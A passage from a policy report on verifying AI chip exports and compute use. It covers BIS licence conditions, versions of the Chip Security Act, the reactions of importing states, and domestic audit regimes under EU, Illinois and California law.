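Chip verifiers may also face owners who try to cheat, with or without the chipmaker's help, which wasn't a problem in the Volkswagen or Boeing case. The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars needed only a car and a public road, but examining chips in a private data centre usually requires the owner's permission, so the licence or agreement has to include a right of access from the start.

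A failure of chip verification may also be much harder to notice than a failure of aircraft certification. Two crashes within five months forced governments to examine MCAS, but a smuggled chip works normally for its new owner, and nothing visible happens when a verifier wrongly passes it. A regulator could look for such failures by submitting some false reports, without telling the verifier which ones are false, and counting how many pass.

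## The exporting government as verifier

The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, can stop NVIDIA from selling a chip abroad, which no private verifier can do. Once the chip has left, BIS has much more trouble locating it, because NVIDIA holds the keys and reference values that a verifier needs to check the chip's reports.

### What BIS can already demand

Exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the law doesn't presume that BIS will grant one, as the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) explains. BIS can therefore attach conditions, such as a named site, a ban on resale or a right to visit. It could probably add a location check without a new law.

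BIS can also demand an exporter's records of a sale and send officers to a buyer's premises to check whether the goods are there. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which restricts trade with that company. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on 23 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

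US officers have no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia, so a visit needs the consent of the owner and the Malaysian government. The owner has a reason to agree because BIS can block its next order.

BIS can't check the reports itself without the chips' public keys and NVIDIA's reference values. It also can't add a location check to a chip, or repair a faulty one, without NVIDIA's signature on the firmware.

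A licence condition could oblige NVIDIA to give BIS the public keys and reference values. BIS should be more reluctant to ask for the firmware-signing key, since anyone who stole it from BIS could alter NVIDIA chips everywhere, including in the United States. It would be safer for BIS to order NVIDIA to write and sign the code, and have a laboratory examine it.

BIS also depends on the industry to learn what is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA's staff told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests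 for comment. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service suggests that at least some of the measures are feasible.

### Three versions of the Chip Security Act

Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025, and the House version followed a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten text 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. In June 2026 Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, offered a further version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

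| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms due | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What satisfies the rule | Location verification | An on-site audit, a company statement, a location check or another method | The same choices |
| Strength of the duty | Whatever is feasible and appropriate | The same, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
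| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The final rule must require a report when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination | The final rule may require such a report |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

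The May 2025 bill would have required every covered chip to have a way to verify its location before it could be exported. The biggest change in the later texts is that one method from the list is enough, and Commerce chooses which. The June text also lets Commerce choose different methods for different regions and companies.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest that smugglers prepare for inspectors.

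The statements that the drafters call "attestations" come from companies, not chips. The June text accepts them from a US company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce must also be satisfied that a US company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A reseller could not meet this condition, but an American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia probably could, and it would then be vouching for itself.

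None of this settles who the verifier is. The June text doesn't name the auditor or the operator of the "trusted landmark server" that would time the chips' replies. Commerce is allowed, but not required, to check a chip's location itself and keep a record of every exported chip and its user. It could leave all the checking to NVIDIA and act only as the relying party.

The bill is also vague about who must install the mechanism. It excludes companies that only fabricate chips for others, and requires Commerce to seek comments on who else the duty should cover. The Congressional Budget Office expects the duty to fall on exporters, while FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, expects it to fall on chip manufacturers. The difference matters when an exporter such as Super Micro ships a server containing NVIDIA GPUs, because only NVIDIA can sign new firmware for them.

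The May 2025 bill would let Commerce require only licence holders to supply details for its record of chips. The June text would extend that requirement to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale or physical security, and would cover "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". Commerce could plausibly use that clause to obtain public keys and reference values.

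The June text doesn't direct Commerce to require an off switch or a location check that needs new hardware, though it doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring either. The May 2025 bill had directed Commerce to study ways of changing how smuggled chips function.

The May 2025 bill has no waiver. Under the June text, Commerce can waive any requirement after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, but only if it finds that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that existing export powers have failed to deal with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce must also give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures. These conditions would make it hard to use the waiver quietly as a favour to one company. Commerce can weaken the rule more easily by recommending very little, because the first mechanisms need only follow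 its own recommendations.

Congress had not settled the matter by 3 December 2026. Lawmakers were circulating revised language for the defence bill, and Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quotes one advocate who put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65%. For a regulator, the most important details in any final text will be whether location checks are compulsory and whether a chip that stops responding triggers a report.

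### The rules of January and November 2026

BIS has meanwhile been writing rules under existing law. In December 2025, President Trump allowed NVIDIA to sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved customers in China. The rule BIS issued in January 2026 adds a test by an outside laboratory in the United States. The laboratory can confirm what a chip is before export, but not who will use it afterwards.

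The laboratory could give BIS its own list of genuine chips if it handled every chip and not just a sample. These chips are assembled in Taiwan, but NVIDIA has to ship them to China through the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff. The laboratory could record each chip's public key before the chip left the country.

On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The rule also restricts remote access to chips in other countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The licence requirement helps a verifier because BIS can now attach conditions to sales in those five countries. Remote access is harder to police. A customer in Beijing can use a chip that never leaves Malaysia and passes every location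 check, so BIS would also need the cloud company's customer records.

### The government's advantages and its record

Besides its legal powers, the government has intelligence that a company lacks. The New York Times reported in October that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintains he never believed this, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Even if he is right, a chipmaker is poorly placed to investigate such suspicions about its own customers.

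BIS's officials also have no sales target, and Congress can expose their decisions. In November, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

However, the approvals suggest that Commerce checked some buyers badly. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times account published in The Business Times, describes New Matrix, a company cleared to build H200 chips into servers. At the time of the review, New Matrix's registered address was a compound that thousands of other firms also used on paper. After its approval, the company moved to a new address, where The New York Times found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling.

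Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the US government put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. Another approved assembler, Maginfra, also had a deserted office, and analysts believed it was an offshoot of Inspur, which is on the Entity List for working with the Chinese military. The connections remain unproven, but the reporters found them by checking corporate records and visiting the buildings, and Commerce could have asked the same questions without secret intelligence.

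The Megaspeed case also raises doubts about enforcement. Lau and colleagues, citing the Times, report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months until NVIDIA's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List about a year later.

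The 25% tariff gives the government a financial interest in H200 sales. The revenue is probably small so far, because shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July. The government's political interest in NVIDIA may be stronger, and could discourage a BIS official who suspected the company of ignoring diversion from pursuing the case.

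Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that location data would let the government rely less on its own judgement. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, believes stricter monitoring would help prevent diversion (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Huang himself told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

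The reply is right about chips that leave the country named in the licence. If servers sold to a company in Malaysia began responding to location checks from China, or stopped responding, BIS would have dated evidence, and an official who ignored it would have to explain why. Location data would have helped much less with New Matrix. BIS had licensed its chips for China, so a check that placed them in China would have passed, whoever was using them. To catch a front company, BIS has to investigate the company's owners before it grants the licence and visit the final customer afterwards.

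### A licence for 10,000 chips in Malaysia

Suppose BIS licenses the sale of 10,000 Blackwell GPUs to a cloud company near Kuala Lumpur and decides to act as verifier itself. Before shipment, NVIDIA gives BIS the serial number and public key of every GPU, along with the reference values for its firmware. The owner agrees to keep the GPUs connected and to admit inspectors. Once a day, a landmark server that BIS controls in Kuala Lumpur times a signed reply from each GPU.

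One Tuesday, 200 GPUs don't reply. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, this fleet should lose fewer than one GPU a week. Separate breakdowns are therefore a very unlikely explanation, but a power cut, a failed network switch or a bad firmware update could silence 200 at once. The licence might set out the response like this:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
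| Day 1 | BIS | Tests its own landmark and checks whether other owners' GPUs have gone silent |
| Day 2 | NVIDIA | Reports any fault in recent firmware and any errors that the GPUs recorded before they stopped |
| Day 3 | Owner | Identifies the servers, explains the silence and reconnects what it can |
| Day 10 | BIS officers, with Malaysia's consent | Visit the site and have each remaining GPU sign a fresh random number |
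| Day 14 | BIS | Tells the owner what it has concluded and what evidence it used |

Suppose 160 of the missing GPUs reappear when the owner replaces a network switch. The owner has receipts for another 12 that it returned to NVIDIA as faulty, and NVIDIA confirms this directly to BIS because a smuggler could forge a receipt. That leaves 28 missing. BIS holds back the owner's next order, demands the site's access logs and passes the case to the Justice Department if the logs suggest a crime. The other 9,960 GPUs keep working, because stopping them would punish customers who had nothing to do with the loss.

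If the owner disputes the finding, a second verifier should examine the same signed replies before BIS takes away the licence.

If BIS had left the checking to the exporter, how soon it learned of the loss could depend on the version of the Act. Under the May 2025 bill, the exporter would have to report credible information that a GPU had been moved or tampered with, and it might argue that silence was not credible information of either. Under the March 2026 text, it would probably have to report the silence itself, after a reasonable time for repairs. Under the June text, whether it had to report the silence would depend on whether Commerce had included a reporting duty in its final rule.

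If Commerce had accepted a yearly audit instead of a daily location check, the 28 GPUs could be gone for months before anyone looked. An auditor who then tested 50 of the 10,000 at random would miss all 28 about 87% of the time (0.9972⁵⁰). Even with the daily check, BIS would learn of the loss only after it had happened, and the missing GPUs would probably still work for whoever had them.

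## Importing states' objections to controls held abroad

A government that lets BIS time replies from chips on its territory gives a foreign agency a lasting role in its data centres. It may object for any of four reasons, and a concession that deals with one may do nothing about the others:

- A foreign party could switch the chips off.
- It could learn where the chips are and how their owners use them.
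- It could change the rules after the buyer has paid.
- Its checks could override local law.

### What each mechanism makes possible

| Objection | Location check | Expiring licence | Foreign firmware-signing key alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | No, unless the chip also enforces the result | Yes, by refusing to renew | Yes, if the owner installs a harmful update |
| Learning location and use | Rough location, and whether the chip is connected | Whether the chip is in use, and perhaps how much | Only if the signed code sends data out |
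| Changing the rules | The verifier can move the pass mark, but the chip keeps working | Yes, at every renewal | Yes, through an update |
| Overriding local law | Possible if local law restricts sending the data abroad | Yes, by stopping a company that has broken no local law | Possible if a foreign government gives the signer orders |

A location check doesn't need a kill switch, as Transformer points out, and it doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or the data the chip is processing. A commercial cloud company may therefore have little to fear from it. A defence ministry might still refuse it, because the chips' replies would show roughly where a new cluster was and when it started up.

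All four objections apply to expiring licences, because whoever holds the licence key can withhold a renewal or attach new conditions to it.

The last column describes chips already on sale. An importer that rejects location checks but buys ordinary NVIDIA GPUs still depends on a foreign firmware-signing key. The owner can reduce the risk by testing each update on a few chips first. The owner can also refuse updates, but that leaves known flaws unrepaired. Cutting the chips off from outside networks would stop most leaks but also prevent any location check.

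Removing every governance feature from the chips would not settle all of the importing states' objections, because the exporter can also change the rules or override local arrangements without using the chip. Some data-centre operators in Southeast Asia had bought chips to serve Chinese customers before the US rule of November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The rule gave operators 90 days to obtain a licence to keep supplying such customers with large amounts of computing power. It also requires operators to find out who ultimately owns their customers. That may be awkward in Malaysia, where an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) says confidentiality agreements bind most operators.

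### China's case against NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and asked for supporting documents. In the statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that unnamed American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature, but it did not identify a flaw in the H20.

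NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, replied within a week, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he denies that NVIDIA's GPUs contain any of the three. He argues that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that attackers could exploit, and distinguishes it from optional software that monitors GPUs with the customer's knowledge and consent.

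The denial covers the chips as sold, but not what a later update could do to them. Outsiders also can't confirm the denial without examining the design. Reber's distinction is less reassuring now that NVIDIA plans to require its monitoring software for some foreign cloud providers, though that software can't stop a chip.

Chinese officials then began to discourage purchases. In August 2025 they urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In September the internet regulator reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, the other NVIDIA chip made for China (Quartz, *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*). When the United States allowed sales of the more powerful H200, Chinese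 officials reportedly limited purchases to special cases such as university laboratories (The Decoder, *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases*, 2026).

NVIDIA did sell Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. NVIDIA has since stopped shipping these chips to China and has not explained why.

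Fear of backdoors only partly explains China's objections. The Decoder reports that Chinese officials considered making H200 buyers purchase domestic chips as well, which would protect Chinese chipmakers but do nothing about a backdoor. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* that China's Ministry of State Security has a team to help Chinese companies acquire or smuggle advanced chips. Beijing seems willing to accept the security risk for some commercial users while it tries to end its dependence on American suppliers. An exporter is therefore unlikely to win back the Chinese market just by promising to leave out tracking.

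### Five importers that still want the chips

The five countries named in the November rule responded very differently from China. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators who want American GPUs have to follow American rules (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country doesn't enforce other states' export controls but would help US officials check companies there (The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*).

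Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said that her country is non-aligned and that its use of the chips breaks no international law (The Jakarta Post, *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs*, 2026). She later said Indonesia would seek talks on the licensing terms. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and said she would talk to Washington "to make sure that the chips are coming" (The Thaiger, *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*, 2026).

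Brazil's government noted that the US rule requires authorisation and is not a ban, and set up a task force to measure its effects. Officials have not ruled out contesting it, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. The Brazilian software association ABES objects that the rule favours American companies. A US-owned cloud company in Brazil can receive chips without a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports, whereas a Brazilian competitor must apply case by case (Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026)). The columnist Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, objects more directly on grounds of sovereignty, arguing that Brazil's freedom to decide on its own technological infrastructure now depends on a foreign power.

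These complaints are about licences, delays and unequal treatment, and none concerns hidden functions in the chips. These countries might therefore accept a location check if it led to quicker approval. But the officials were responding to a licensing rule and might be less willing to accept a compulsory check on every chip.

### Importing states as checkers

An importing state can do some of the checking itself. Malaysia introduced a permit requirement in 2025 for high-performance American AI chips leaving or passing through the country, though its digital minister has since given July 2026 as the date of such requirements. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* says the requirement effectively made Malaysia an extension of US export controls. Malaysian customs officers can examine shipping records and prosecute offenders under Malaysian law, which BIS can't do.

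A permit rule does little against a smuggler who never applies, unless the government already knows which chips are in the country. On 1 December 2026, Johari told Malaysia's Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and asked the United States for a list of buyers (The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*). Malaysia also plans to make data centres declare any GPUs subject to US export controls.

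Singapore has better records of the chips on its own territory, and Wong says the government knows exactly how local data centres use them. But Singapore accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's revenue, while only 1% of the chips were in use there. Local tracking therefore can't cover most of the chips that companies buy through Singapore.

The investigation of Megaspeed shows the problems that arise when governments don't share what they know. Singapore began investigating the company in February 2025 but didn't learn until around June that BIS was interested in it too, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. BIS then carried out an on-site check with Singapore's help. Singapore also asked the American server maker Super Micro for information, received very little and told US officials about the difficulty. The Business Times' *Indonesia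 assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) cites a report that Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's office and found server racks without GPUs, but the police say they haven't carried out any search.

The exporter could give the importing state's customs agency the serial numbers of the chips in each shipment, and the agency could confirm which ones arrived. This would be an easy improvement because it would require no new function in the chips.

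The importing state, however, may not want to find a violation. Data-centre and cloud projects accounted for RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about 35% (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The United States has some leverage to counter this reluctance. BIS considers a country's export controls and cooperation when it reviews a licence, and the November rule allows penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *EUA restringem exportação de chips de IA para o Brasil* (2026). But a government that expects to be punished for diversion may prefer not to look for it. BIS should give better treatment to a country that reports its own smugglers than to one that reports nothing.

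### The exporter's reply

The exporter can argue that nobody has to buy its chips, and that a buyer who accepts a location check in the contract has agreed to it. Johari seems to accept this argument. It is weaker when the buyer has no other comparable supplier, and it doesn't cover terms that change after the sale. The terms were still changing after the November rule. Four days after BIS announced it, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad (The Jakarta Post, *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad*, 2026).

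The exporter could also offer buyers faster approval in return for better evidence. However, the November rule bases its exemption on American ownership, so a Malaysian company that could prove the location of every chip would still need a case-by-case licence, as would a company that could prove nothing. Singapore and the United States have agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, and could use those talks to try such an exchange.

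Finally, as the exporter can point out, buyers already depend on the chipmaker for updates, so a location check adds less foreign control than critics may suppose. But buyers have accepted updates on the understanding that the chipmaker wants its products to work. A law that lets a government decide what the updates must do would make misuse more likely, even if the chipmaker still held the signing key.

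### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

Critics reply that controls will drive buyers to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has thanked Trump and said that overtaking the United States was only a "matter of time". Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Huawei spends more than $27 billion a year on research.

The same newspaper reports evidence that Chinese companies still find American chips hard to replace. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access to foreign data centres supplied 24% of China's AI computing and smuggled NVIDIA chips another 22%. After the November rule, the Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million data-centre lease in Indonesia. Another developer, Zhipu, had yet to release a model planned for November, and the rule could delay it further. These companies would have had less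 trouble if Huawei could have supplied equivalent chips immediately. This evidence is a poor guide to the position in five years, when Huawei may have caught up.

There is less evidence from outside China. An analyst at RHB Investment Bank thinks cloud providers in Malaysia may buy from several suppliers in future, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Those suppliers could include other American companies.

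Most of this evidence concerns buyers who can't get NVIDIA chips, or whose government discourages them from buying. It doesn't show how many would reject a chip because of a location check. The clearest test would be the choice of a buyer who could get either an NVIDIA chip with a check or a Huawei chip without one. China's restrictions on the H20 suggest that suspicion alone can reduce sales, since they followed a dispute over functions that NVIDIA denies exist.

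### What an exporter could concede

| Concession | Main objection it answers | Security cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers by country | Learning location and use | The exporter can't see chips move within a permitted country |
| Verifier on local soil | Overriding local law | Local authorities could seize the server or change its answers |
| Open firmware | Hidden shutdown or spying | Attackers can study the same code |
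| No remote shutdown | Switching off | Smuggled chips keep working |
| Local co-signer for updates | Changing the rules | The co-signer can block a security patch |
| Appeal procedure | Overriding local law | A smuggler gains time |

If the verifier gave only country-level answers, it would tell the exporter only whether a chip had passed. The test should be whether the chip is outside China, because near the border with Singapore a timed reply may not be able to show that the chip is in Malaysia. The exporter would miss early signs of smuggling. For example, if an owner moved 200 GPUs from a licensed data centre to a warehouse in another Malaysian city and connected them there, they would still pass. The verifier could keep the timings sealed and release them to both governments in a dispute.

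A verifier in the importing country could keep detailed records under local law. To guard against false answers, the exporter could run a second landmark server in a neighbouring country and time replies from a sample of the same chips. If the local server reported all of them present but the foreign one got no replies, the two governments would have a specific discrepancy to investigate.

Publishing the firmware's source code would let an importing state's own experts look for hidden functions. They would also have to compile the code and check that its measurements match those the chips report, because the chipmaker could publish one program and install another. Even then, they couldn't rule out a hidden function built into the hardware. Publication might help attackers find flaws sooner, but it might also help people who would report them.

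An exporter that relies on location checks loses little by promising not to use remote shutdown, because it can still withhold the owner's next chip order. However, the importer may doubt that promise as long as the chipmaker can add a shutdown function in a later update.

A local co-signer would strengthen the promise. Chips would accept a change to their governance functions only if both the chipmaker and a body in the importing country had signed it. This is a form of threshold signing and carries the same risk of deadlock, which could hold up an urgent repair. Limiting the local body's veto to governance functions would reduce that risk, but someone would have to decide which updates affected those functions. The exporter should probably offer this concession only to countries that won't accept less.

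An appeal procedure would have few drawbacks if the accused owner's chips kept running and only new deliveries stopped. The appeal panel could include a member chosen by each government, and it should have a deadline for ruling.

### Signs that acceptance is failing

One owner's chips may stop replying because of theft or a broken network switch, but if dozens of unrelated owners in the same country disconnect theirs in one week, their government may have told them to. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should ask that government before treating each owner as a suspected smuggler, because an owner can't safely obey BIS if its own regulator has ordered the opposite.

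A ban on buying foreign chips may begin with warnings about government use. Chinese officials warned most strongly against using NVIDIA's H20 in government work, and about a month later the regulator had reportedly told large private companies to stop buying another NVIDIA chip. An exporter that sees similar warnings in another country should offer concessions while private companies there are still free to buy.

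A demand for source code can be hard to interpret. A government that names the laboratory, the code it wants to examine and the result that would satisfy it may be looking for a way to approve the chips. If it responds to each disclosure with a broader demand, it probably has already decided against the chips or wants the code for its own industry. Before handing over any copies, the exporter can find out what the government wants by offering an inspection at a secure site, with written terms for approval.

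## The domestic regulator as verifier

A regulator that checks companies in its own country can enforce its demands in court, whereas a US inspector needs Malaysia's consent to enter a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Depending on its powers, the regulator can demand invoices, question engineers, inspect machines and fine a company that lies. It then has evidence besides the chip's report, so a missing report matters less.

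Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer claims that its new model stayed below that. If each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, reaching the threshold takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours,

or about 32,000 GPUs running for 90 days. At 700 watts each, they would draw about 22 MW before cooling. A regulator could look for a run of that size in purchase records, electricity bills and cloud invoices. Close cases are harder, because invoices show how long the GPUs ran but not how hard they worked. The developer could argue that its GPUs managed only 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which would put the same run at 75% of the threshold. A trustworthy count from the chips would settle the argument.

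No regulator has such a count yet. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. For domestic rules, Ansari suggests adapting the GPUs' existing debugging counters, if cloud companies cooperate. Owners could tamper with these counters, but a regulator that can question staff and seize records has other ways to catch them.

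### When the regulator checks the reports itself

In the simplest arrangement, the chips send their signed reports directly to the regulator. The regulator sees all the raw data, so no company can make a bad result look better before the regulator receives it.

A regulator with too little expertise might accept whatever reference values the chipmaker supplies and pass everything. Sending it deliberately false reports as a test would expose this. It would also be a warning sign if the regulator found violations only at small companies.

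The regulator would build a list of the country's AI clusters and their firmware versions. Foreign spies would want that list, and so might the police or the tax authority. Outsiders would struggle to detect misuse unless another body kept a log of every search, with the official's name and the reason. Without that log, a company might find out only when its data turned up in an unrelated investigation.

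### When cloud companies check and report

Cloud companies could instead check the chips in their own data centers and send totals or warnings to the regulator. They would keep the raw data unless the regulator asked for it. Ansari notes that these companies already record chip-hours, chip types, network connections and power use to bill customers and detect fraud.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a cloud company adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A developer could split a run among several cloud companies to stay below the threshold at each, but a regulator that received every company's totals could add them together. Because the developer might rent under a different name at each company, the cloud companies would also have to find out who ultimately owns each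 customer.

Software classifiers can help identify AI training runs from signs such as power use and network traffic. They were 95% accurate in research that Ansari cites, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. They would also raise many false alarms about honest customers. Suppose a cloud company runs 2,000 large jobs in a month, 100 of which are AI training, and a classifier is right about 95% of the jobs of each kind. It flags 95 of the training jobs and also 95 of the other 1,900, so half its flags are wrong. It therefore makes sense to question the customer about a flagged job before deciding whether to stop it.

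This arrangement fails if a cloud company stays silent to protect a large customer. The regulator could detect this by comparing the company's totals with the customer's invoices or the site's electricity use. Developers that own their data centres are a bigger problem, because they are checking themselves.

### When licensed auditors check

In the third arrangement, a private auditor licensed by the regulator examines the chips' reports. The auditor sees the raw data, often on the developer's premises, while the regulator may see only the auditor's written opinion.

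An auditor paid by the developer may be lenient, as Europe's test houses could be with the carmakers that paid them. The regulator could detect this by sending a second auditor to check the same signed reports. A developer might also show the auditors only some of its clusters. Both auditors would then pass it, and the regulator would have to compare the auditors' lists of chips with the chipmaker's sales records.

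The second check is possible only if the reports still exist. A developer that fears leaks may refuse to let an auditor take copies away. The auditor could then keep a cryptographic hash of each report, which reveals nothing about the contents but would later show whether the developer had altered the file.

### What existing laws allow

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Articles 91 to 93 don't explicitly give the Commission a right to enter a data centre.

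The Act also requires developers to document the computation and energy used in training. The Commission could compare the two figures, but a developer that doesn't know its energy use may calculate it from the computation. The figures would then agree even if both were wrong. Signed reports from the chips would be better evidence, and the Commission could probably ask the developer for them under its power to demand information.

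Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the annual audits start in 2028 and apply to frontier model developers with revenue above $500 million. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

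The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could include chip reports. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on site and may restrict copying. The state receives a redacted version of the auditor's report.

That version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer that falsely reported a lower number would appear to be outside the law and would not have to hire an auditor. Illinois would therefore benefit most from evidence about developers that nobody is auditing. Only the state or the cloud companies could collect that evidence.

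California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither obliges a developer to hire one. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set, by 2028, the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own technologies and methods, which could include chip attestations. Designated organisations must report their methods and any changes in funding to the state each year, but they needn't report their audit results. Developers may still want an audit, because a court can consider it if someone sues them over harm.

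The second law is stricter about auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must keep supporting documents for ten years and report any material gap in the evidence or access they were given. An auditor that asked for chip reports and didn't get them would probably have to report this in writing. Auditors also can't evaluate a system they operate for the client, which should prevent a cloud company from auditing a cluster it runs for a developer.

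The federal government has relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. Each company agrees to work with an outside auditor or evaluator that reports to a committee of the company's own board, according to passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A regulator might therefore never see a bad result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. NVIDIA's signature changes little for chip verification because the commitments cover AI models, not the keys and firmware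 in its chips.

| Provision | Who checks | Requires evidence from chips? | Permits it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | No | Probably, if needed to assess compliance |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | No | Yes, if reasonably necessary for the audit |
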